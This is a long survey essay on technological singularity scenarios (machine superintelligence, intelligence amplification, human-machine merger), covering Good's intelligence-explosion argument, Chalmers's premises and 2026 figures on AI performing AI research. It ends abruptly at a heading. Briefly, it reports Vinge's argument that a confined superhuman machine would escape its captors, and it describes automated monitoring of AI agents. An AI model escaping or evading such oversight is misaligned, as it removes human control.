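# Artificial general intelligence, intelligence amplification or human-technology merger: three scenarios for a technological singularity

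## What a technological singularity is supposed to be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which minds far more capable than today's humans drive change so fast that older ways of understanding human affairs fail. People who expect one mostly agree on this definition but disagree about whose minds these would be. The candidates are machines that think on their own, people enhanced by tools or biology beyond the present human range, and beings in whom person and machine are inseparable. The idea dates from the 1950s and took roughly its present shape in 1993. It combines several claims that a reader can accept or reject separately.

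### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, who had died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a mathematician, a founder of game theory and an early theorist of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and human life were changing ever faster and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

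Ulam wrote only that one sentence about it before turning, in the next paragraph, to von Neumann's sense of humour. He didn't date the conversation or quote it directly. The sentence doesn't mention minds cleverer than ours, but later writers treat it as the founding definition, which is a lot to rest on a remembered remark.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that this change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge thought, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never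 properly absorbed". He wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that had not ended by the end of 2026.

Why should minds matter so much more than, say, engines? Vinge's answer was an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because the world itself has to run the trial. Humans can run the trial in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster again would stand to us roughly as we stand to the other animals, and one of the things it could work on is the design of still better minds. (Writers call that feedback loop an intelligence explosion, a phrase from the statistician I. J. Good.)

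Vinge also described a world without a singularity. Hardware would improve for a while and then level off, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have extraordinary equipment and might well call the period a golden age, but progress would have ended. So by his definition, even spectacular technology is not in itself a singularity.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no finite value, as 1/*x* has none at *x* = 0. The inventor Ray Kurzweil starts from this sense in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), so readers reasonably ask what is supposed to become infinite. Vinge answered that nothing is. He took the metaphor from physics, where the centre of a black hole is a singularity. The Long Now Foundation's account of his idea quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that our ability to predict the future would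 break down at such a point. Vinge used the comparison to describe a place where a simple, smooth model stops working and a more complicated one has to replace it. The objection that growth cannot be infinite therefore does not apply to his version.

### The separate claims

Since Vinge, a good many authors have used the word for a good many things. Amnon Eden, of a London think tank called the Sapience Project, spent several years collecting arguments from defenders and critics. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has the same three components:

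- Acceleration: some quantity grows at an increasing rate.
- Discontinuity: the growth leads to a turning point in human history, which might take hours or might take decades.
- Superintelligence: minds appear that exceed ours by so much that measures such as IQ no longer tell us anything about them.

The acceleration component is loosely defined because each author chooses what is accelerating. Good had intelligence in mind, Kurzweil the amount of computation a dollar buys, and others the output of the whole economy, so two people who both believe in "acceleration" can have quite different curves in mind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, says a singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity and claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will break the continuity of human history. This definition is a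 better basis for argument because proponents have to say what is growing.

The components do come apart in practice. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measures the complexity of galaxies, living things, societies and machines by a single number, the energy that flows through a system for its mass. Chaisson finds that evolution on this measure has been speeding up, and he accepts superintelligence as a likely next step. He does not accept the discontinuity. Seen over the history of the cosmos, he argues, the arrival of minds beyond ours need be no more important than the arrival of earlier complex systems. Chaisson could watch everything Vinge predicted come true and still decline to call it a singularity. (Someone who has to live through it may find the cosmic view less of a comfort.)

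Another way of dividing the claim came out of a 1998 debate, for which the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen did. The people invited, listed in Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, were a fair sample of the singularity theorists of the time, meaning the writers who treat the singularity as a real possibility and argue about its causes, timing or effects. They included Good, the artificial intelligence researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson, several economists, the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, and the philosophers Max More and Nick Bostrom.

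The open debate afterwards took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group within transhumanism, the movement that seeks to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Bostrom had joined that movement in the 1990s, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes it as fractious and quasi-utopian. Chislenko (1998) announced the published exchange to fellow Extropians in *Singularity Discussion in Extropy Online*, calling the concept of a singularity very interesting and highly controversial, with people arguing over everything from its definition to its consequences.

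Still, the circle was small and most of them had sought out the subject, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. In his reply to the thirteen, Vinge himself said he suspected he had come to the topic hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need.

Bostrom distinguished three claims that people were making under the name "singularity". "Verticality" is the claim that technological change becomes extremely fast, "Superintelligence" that greater-than-human minds come into existence, and "Unpredictability" that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If the change were fast and the minds superhuman but the aftermath fairly foreseeable, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one whose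 nature Vinge had got wrong. Bostrom thought this question was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

Vinge more or less settled it. He reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive after a few more years of technical progress, and progress after that would be harder to understand, in kind, than the advances of the past. The speed, Vinge wrote, was just a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He also agreed with Bostrom about a useful test case, nanotechnology that can build almost anything molecule by molecule, in a world without superintelligence. Both men said that this would not produce a singularity. That leaves superintelligence as the part of the definition that cannot go, with a mild form of unpredictability attached. (Whether the aftermath is strictly unknowable is a further dispute.)

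In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) granted that if our descendants survive and keep improving their technology for a billion years, superhuman artificial intelligence may well appear, and that we might find its world very hard to imagine. He rejected the timetable, on which such machines arrive within a few decades and then transform themselves within a few years, calling it "a radical claim few people endorse". In Bostrom's terms, Hanson did not dispute Superintelligence as an eventual outcome, but he strongly disputed Verticality.

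It may not be possible to hold every claim at full strength. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had also been on Hanson's list, later sorted the field into three schools on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He found that their core claims support one another while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends a smooth curve of progress to the end of the century is making a forecast, and so cannot also hold that forecasting stops when superhuman minds arrive.

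### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge named two meanings of "greater than human" while disputing the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely. He compared the machine to a person locked in their own house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Each minute for the captors would give the prisoner nearly two years to plan, so Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually find a way out.

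You would manage this without being any cleverer than you are now. Vinge called this kind of superiority, in which a mind like a human one runs faster, weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a different quality of mind. To show why speed alone does not produce it, he asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. At the captors' ratio, a thousand years of dog life would take about nine hours, and Vinge evidently thought all that thinking would not add up to a single human insight. A fuller text of the essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), adds in brackets that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

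The dog example is a good argument that a faster mind would still lack some abilities, but a much weaker argument that strong superhumanity is possible. Our being above dogs does not imply that anything could be above us in the same way. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what such a mind would be like. More, for one, thought that a machine of human ability was quite likely but doubted the further step to real superintelligence. He added that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for its experiments to finish and for slower people to cooperate, so weak superhumanity might change the world less abruptly than its speed alone suggests.

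By 1998 Vinge had come to take seriously a case that fits neither label very well. Most of what goes on in a human mind is not conscious, and the same could be true of a superhuman one. Vinge pictured a creature whose conscious, deciding part was hardly deeper than a person's, but that drew on an enormous amount of hidden coordination and calculation. To the creature, this might feel like being a human with extraordinarily good intuition. The description fits a creature that began as either a person or a program.

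### Whose intelligence?

The definition as a whole likewise specifies a level of intelligence but not who or what reaches it. Vinge intended this. His 1993 essay allowed for several ways of reaching that level, from computers that "wake up" to improvements in human biology. During the 1998 debate, in a message that Hanson (1998) passed on to the mailing list, Vinge stressed that his two points did not restrict the form of the world afterwards. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) still said that the exact form was unclear, and described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect "that surpasses present-day humans".

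Because the definition compares these minds with "present-day" humans, an enhanced person can qualify. If the minds had to surpass all humans, including enhanced ones, no enhanced person could qualify, and the definition would limit the singularity to machines.

Vinge complained that most people who hear about superhuman intelligence picture a computer. Eden found that the public debate confuses two meanings of "the singularity". Some writers mean the arrival of superintelligent machines, which they often present as a catastrophe. Others mean the rise of superintelligent human descendants, which they usually present as a triumph. Eden therefore asks whether a writer means AI or intelligence amplification (IA), and he counts the merging of human biology with technology as IA.

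Intelligence amplification and human-technology merger need separate headings, which makes three scenarios instead of two. A person who uses a better tool is still the one doing the thinking, but in a true merger we can no longer say that.

In the AI scenario, the singularity comes from machines that think on their own and surpass humans. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can. A chess program illustrates the scenario in one narrow domain, since it chooses its moves without human help and beats nearly everyone.

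In the IA scenario, humans remain the thinkers, and tools, networks or biology raise their abilities past the present human range. A simple example is a strong chess player teamed with a chess program, where the player questions the program and then chooses the move. Vinge wanted tournaments to admit such teams. He also thought that in 1993 someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test.

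In the human-technology merger (HTM) scenario, human minds and machines join so closely that neither is a separate thinker. Everyday life has no full example, but a cochlear implant partly resembles one. It turns sound into electrical signals and sends them directly to the auditory nerve. The wearer simply hears, without consulting the device as the chess player consults the program. The implant only restores part of an ordinary human ability, while the HTM scenario supposes a connection for thinking that is at least as close and produces results no unaided person could match.

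## The AI scenario: machines that surpass their makers

In the AI scenario, people build the first capable machine, and each generation of machines then develops the next without human ideas or decisions, though people may still supply the electricity. A rough test is whether better models would keep appearing if everyone at an AI laboratory left for good. If the work would stop because nobody was there to choose the next experiment, the laboratory only has very good tools.

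In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) describes how an intelligence explosion might look to outsiders. Robots would build computers from blueprints that the machines supply, and humans, who think slowly, would matter less and less to the process. Humans could soon only watch "some massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter". The main reason to think this could happen is an argument from 1965.

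### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Much of what followed was brain theory, since Good expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The famous argument takes only three sentences, which come to five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
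2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The argument also depends on someone building the first machine. I. J. Good thought this would more likely than not happen by the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his prediction that the machine would use neural circuitry was a good guess.

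Step 3 is a little vague about what the new machines would be better than. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues more specifically that a machine better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, then it can design one more intelligent than itself.

Most of the problems are in step 4. Even if every machine could build a better successor, there might be no explosion, because the improvements could shrink or each could take longer than the last. The machines would also have to use their ability, and Good gives no reason why they would.

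Good's final step holds only if the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation leaves out this condition, but Vinge included it in 1993. The explosion doesn't depend on it, because a disobedient machine could still be excellent at engineering.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent has to say which part is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

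- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++, Chalmers's term for superintelligence in a machine. He also counts people with enough electronic implants as AI+, so his conclusion is somewhat broader than the AI scenario. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, a far more cautious timetable than Vinge's.

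Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, so we should eventually be able to make a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would, and this would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Someone who thinks the mind depends on a non-physical process that nobody can copy will reject both arguments. In 2010 Chalmers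 thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

The extension premise depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve and the improvements yield more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody produces geniuses by refining the process. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because a more accurate model of a brain is still only a model of that brain. But the premise now looks fairly safe, because engineers routinely improve programs and learning methods, and today's leading systems come from machine learning.

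The argument depends most on the amplification premise. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by a certain ratio, it must produce a successor that is better by at least the same ratio, and each successor must do likewise until they reach AI++. This premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes this thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

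If each generation of machines is 10% better than the one before, 49 generations produce a hundredfold gain. Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on, which adds up to a total gain of only about 21% even if the series continues forever. Machines design better machines endlessly in both cases, but hardly anyone would call the second an explosion.

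Chalmers's argument only requires the thesis to hold for one type of system, over enough generations. In principle the loop could start below the human level, with a system that is mediocre at most things but good at improving itself. The argument also works if intelligence is not a single thing, as long as some ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself, and the abilities we care about, such as science or warfare, improve along with it. If they don't, the result might be a system that is superhuman at programming but not much good at anything else.

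### The loop as an equation

Let *I* be the level of machine intelligence, with *I* = 1 at the start. A simple model of the feedback is:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*p*

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant *c* sets the initial speed, here 0.1 a year, so the machine at first improves by 10% of its initial level per year. The exponent *p* describes how much a rise in intelligence speeds up further improvement, after allowing for any increase in difficulty. If *p* is 1, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If *p* is 2, it improves four times as fast, and if *p* is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as fast.

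| Level of *I* | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.103 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| Year 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Year 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| Year 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With *p* = 2, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next fifteen months, and the infinite series of doublings fits into ten years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the same pattern for computing speed in 1985. Suppose machines do the research needed to build faster computers, and each doubling of speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one because the machines run twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The speed grows without limit as the four-year mark approaches.

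Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. Chislenko made the same distinction in 1998, writing that if we can model a small insect now, a million times more memory and speed will only get us a lot of very fast insects.

Neither Chalmers nor Hutter expects physics to allow anything infinite. The equation must have stopped describing a real machine by the point where the last column shows infinity. Hutter doesn't find the physical limits very reassuring, because today's computers are so far from them that a great deal could happen before anyone reached them.

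For any *p* above 1, the modelled level becomes infinite at year 1/(*c*(*p* − 1)). That is year 100 for *p* = 1.1, so the date is still far off when *p* is only slightly above 1. If *p* is 1 or below, the level stays finite, though it may still rise quickly. Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and about twenty years if it doubled every two years. He contrasts this with a model of Bostrom's, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

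Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also suggests what determines *p*. It describes the rate of improvement as the design effort divided by the difficulty of making progress, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. If the machines supply the effort in proportion to their intelligence, *p* is 1 when the difficulty stays constant, 0.5 when it rises with the square root of intelligence, and above 1 when it falls as the machines improve. People who agree about everything else in the AI scenario can therefore expect quite different futures because they disagree about how the difficulty changes.

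They can also disagree about whether *p* stays the same. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted that kind of growth and forecast an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed long before then.

The physicist and novelist Benford observed in the 1998 debate that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. He had in mind power failures, glitches and the envy of the people left behind, but the remark also holds mathematically. Subtracting 0.01 · *I*³ from the right side of the equation with *p* = 2 lowers the initial speed only from 0.1 to 0.09, but it keeps the level from ever passing 10.

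### Easy improvements, slow experiments

In these terms, Hanson's objection in the 1998 debate was that *p* falls, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and although students also learn how to learn, the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. He thought many people instead had in mind a lone engineer repeatedly making itself 1% smarter. If each improvement were equally hard, the engineer would finish each one sooner than the last, and its intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time.

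Hanson also had evidence on a larger scale. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but they rose steadily, though one might have expected smarter people to find ways to raise them faster and faster. For decades engineers also had better and better computers to design chips with, but chips did not start to improve more quickly. As Hanson put it, the engineers got smarter while their design tasks got harder.

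One reply is that neither of these loops was closed. A higher IQ score did not enable anyone to redesign a brain, and the engineers who designed chips still had ordinary human intelligence. This reply works better for IQ than for chips, because computers were helping to make better computers, and the record does not show how much the human part of the work slowed progress.

Hanson's economic point is harder to answer. A mind that calculates twice as fast cuts the cost of certain kinds of production once. The economy's output then jumps once, after which growth may continue at its old rate. An explosion requires each jump to cause another at least as large.

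Hanson accepts that growth could accelerate suddenly, but he doubts that a mind improving itself would be the cause. Hutter recounts his later argument that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggested that if machine intelligence caused another change like those, output might double every month or even every week.

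More, who expected superintelligence to come from a closer integration of people and machines, doubted that a machine with human-level intelligence would be better than humans at moving beyond that level. Humans have had human-level intelligence all along, he argued, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it.

Even if one did, besides waiting for experiments and slower people, it would need money and would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations it dealt with. More's example was the computer, which businesses used for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to rearrange their work around it. He thought a few very fast minds would make little difference to the world. Millions of them working together would bring impressive progress, which he called a surge instead of a singularity.

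An obvious answer to More's objection is that software is easy to copy, so millions of copies might not take long to arrive. Chalmers adds that even if the gains in intelligence run out early, a modest gain combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. AI research also has fewer delays than most science because its experiments are computer programs, which don't require growing cells or recruiting patients. But the programs still need time to run and chips that someone has to build, so More's objection seems to still apply, though to making chips rather than to laboratory work.

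Thorstad quantifies some of these worries. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A machine may be better at research than a person, but it too would be left with the harder discoveries.

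Still, chips kept improving at the usual pace throughout that eighteenfold decline, because the industry put in vastly more money and people. A closed loop would supply its own extra researchers, since each improvement would produce better ones and cheaper computing would allow more of them. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but the effort has to grow faster than the difficulty. Some models that predict explosive growth already include the decline.

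Bottlenecks are a harder problem. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. To produce an intelligence explosion, machines would have to clear every major bottleneck, including mining, power generation and the construction of chip factories.

Thorstad's most convincing criticism is of Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that a 10% increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He compared Alan Turing with an average human, arguing that a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to produce the computer while the average human produced nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It also confuses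 intelligence with design ability, because many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did. One comparison can't support a claim about dozens of generations of machines. The thesis is left with little evidence, though this doesn't show that it is false.

Another of Thorstad's arguments has held up less well. He observed that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in areas such as chess ratings and weather forecasting, and he invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. The evaluation organisation METR now tracks one candidate, the length of task that AI can reliably complete on its own, measured by the time a human would need. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this length has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven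 months earlier. But a longer task does not necessarily reflect a proportionate gain in intelligence. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also warns that one of the recent jumps might be due to an unusually large increase in training compute, which companies may be unable to sustain.

### How much AI research AI does

Until recently, the argument had to rely on analogies with schools, drugs and fish. In 2026, the leading companies began publishing figures on how much of their own research is done by AI. These figures bear much more directly on the loop that Good described.

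Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model then graded the results on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic's models were therefore judging their own part in the work, which is a reason for some caution.

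By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means roughly that the model did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. The index therefore measures how far people have moved from doing the work to overseeing it. In August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

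The oversight at Anthropic is itself largely automatic. In August, a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of the more than one billion decisions that AI agents made. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check and passes about 50 of them to humans.

In September, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), people still choose the research goals, pick out the promising ideas and findings, and make the final decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. Machines would have to take over these decisions before AI could improve itself without human direction.

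In a November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models efficiently. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, and that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

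These figures measure success on tasks that researchers chose to give an agent, presumably because they thought it might manage them. The gap between 79% and 25% is also relevant to Chalmers's worry that abilities may not improve together. A loop that depends on both kinds of work can go only as fast as people can make up for the agent's weaker ability.

A closed loop would also need machines that choose well what to try next. Anthropic tested this by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and checking whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher had. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, gentic.news reports. Since these were all hard moments, the result doesn't mean that Claude would run a whole project better. Anthropic still considered humans better at choosing which problems matter and recognising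 dead ends. It thought the most likely future was compounding gains with people setting the direction, and it treated full self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, as a separate possibility.

### Is the research getting faster?

A laboratory could hand most of its tasks to machines and still not progress much faster. According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its new model, Mythos Preview. But the company's August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), said that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, though the company did not believe that AI had doubled its pace.

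This would not have surprised More, since researchers who write code four times as fast still wait for training runs and for each other. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the improvement it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers would need to work at about five times their normal speed. If that is right, a true fourfold gain should already have come close to doubling the pace of progress, so perhaps the staff overestimated how much the model helped them. Todd's review of the public evidence similarly concludes that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly.

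None of these numbers is an estimate of *p*. Estimating *p* would require observing several rounds in which better models sped up the making of the next ones, and knowing how much harder each round was than the last. In the first year of the example above, the three curves differ by less than 1%, so a fast start is weak evidence of what follows. Better data may not arrive in time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in METR's evaluations that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect or to rule out in advance, and criticizes the evidence for depending almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

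People might also decide to stop. Chalmers thought this the most likely defeater, since as the singularity came closer, most humans might not want to create such machines, or might actively prevent others from doing so. Some of those closest to the work have begun to argue for at least a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on pacing frontier development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. The same weekend, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It intends that system to work under human supervision, so even if OpenAI meets the date, the AI scenario will not have begun until that supervision ends.

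## The IA scenario: people made more capable

In the IA scenario, people still do the thinking and choose the aims, but tools, networks or biology make them far more capable. Good software that improves people only a little does not qualify. If machines do the advanced work and people only oversee it, that is the AI scenario, even if people are formally in charge.

### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

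The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the idea precisely in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He argued that solving a problem comes down to selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, such as one chess move from all the legal ones. If so, what we call intellectual power may be "power of appropriate selection", and a machine can amplify a selection much as a crane amplifies the push of a hand on a lever.

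Ten yes-or-no decisions are enough to pick one item out of about a thousand. If a person makes ten such decisions while setting up a machine, and the machine then makes thirty more that follow from them, together they pick one item out of about a trillion, with no extra work by the person. Ashby's precedent for this kind of amplifier was the genes, which build a better brain than they could have specified in detail. He also thought that a black box that kept selecting correct answers would show the equivalent of high intelligence, so his amplifier is close to an AI. It still needs a person to decide which answers count as correct.

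The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider looked at how the two partners might divide the work. In 1957 he kept a record of his own working hours. As Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, reported, about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed several hours of calculation to make six sets of experimental results comparable, and then a few seconds to see what they meant. He proposed that computers should do this preparation while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. (He was the only subject of his study, and hoped that he wasn't typical.)

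Taken literally, Licklider's figure means that a machine that did the 85% instantly would make him nearly seven times as fast, and no further improvement to the machine could make him faster. A similar bottleneck might slow an intelligence explosion, but here the bottleneck is the person. Licklider also expected benefits beyond speed. He noticed that he had been choosing problems by whether the clerical work was feasible, so a better assistant might also have led him to attempt different ones.

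Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the period before then might last ten years or five hundred. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". He did not want to count as partnerships the systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully, leaving human operators with the jobs that the machine couldn't do. He suggested that these might be called "humanly extended machines".

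Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later became famous for the computer mouse, thought people and machines should be improved together. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* treats them as parts of one system: a person, their language and tools, the methods for using them, and the training. To show how much depends on simple tools, he tied a brick to a pencil and measured how much it slowed writing. A civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records and developed differently.

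Engelbart also saw that the process could reinforce itself, because better-equipped people can work on how to equip people better. His laboratory tried this by using its own software to develop the next version. Good published a similar argument about machines three years after Engelbart's report, but Engelbart's process includes people, who change little even after many rounds.

### Is it the easier road?

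In 1993 Vinge argued that IA was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because humans can already see, speak, plan and learn, which are the hardest abilities to develop. He thought building on these abilities ought to be simpler than working out what humans are and then making a machine that matches them. He cited two conjectural precedents. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is a great driving force in evolution.

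IA has a big head start because evolution has already solved some very hard problems. Even so, making the brain much more capable may be harder than building an intelligence from scratch. The brain came without design documents, its parts grew together, and nobody can shut it down to try a new arrangement. Software is much easier to copy, alter and test.

Large improvements may also be hard to find, because a simple change that made people much cleverer with few drawbacks would probably have evolved already. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg replied that humans evolved under limits that no longer hold, such as scarce food, and that selection favoured results people may not want, such as leaving more offspring. Some simple improvements with few drawbacks may therefore exist, but anyone who proposes one should be able to explain why it hasn't already evolved.

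The part of Vinge's argument that has aged worst is his assumption that the builders of AI would have to work out what humans are. They largely skipped that step by training today's leading systems on enormous quantities of text and pictures that people had produced. They too could therefore start from solutions that evolution and several thousand years of writing had already provided. Vinge's premise that it is easier to build on those solutions now supports AI almost as well as it supports IA.

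Vinge was partly right about how IA would arrive. He counted every improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on as a small increase over natural intelligence, and observed that the developers mostly didn't see it that way. He also wanted AI research to continue, since he expected advances in one field to be useful in the other. His list of projects included programs that let people use their intuition to guide a search, and decision aids that take guidance from the user as well as giving it. He also wrote about direct links into the brain, which belong mostly to the merger scenario.

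### Networks of people

A group can be more capable than any of its members. In 1993, Vinge proposed treating a team on a computer network as a "combination organism" and inventing something like rules of order to keep the group on task and separate each member's expertise from their ego. He also thought, rightly, that the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list and that people vastly underestimated it.

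In a small example from 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to help find a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics in the comments on his blog. Within 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 comments, and Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. This was impressively fast, but some later similar projects stalled, and Gowers's project produced the sort of proof that a few excellent mathematicians might have found without the blog.

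It is hard to decide what would count as success on this route. A network would have to outperform existing organisations by an enormous margin and keep getting better at improving itself. Outperforming every individual would not be enough, because large companies already routinely design and build airliners, which nobody could do alone. By that standard, the singularity would have happened long ago. Adding members to the network would help for a while, but they would also have to spend time reading each other's comments.

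### Choosing among embryos

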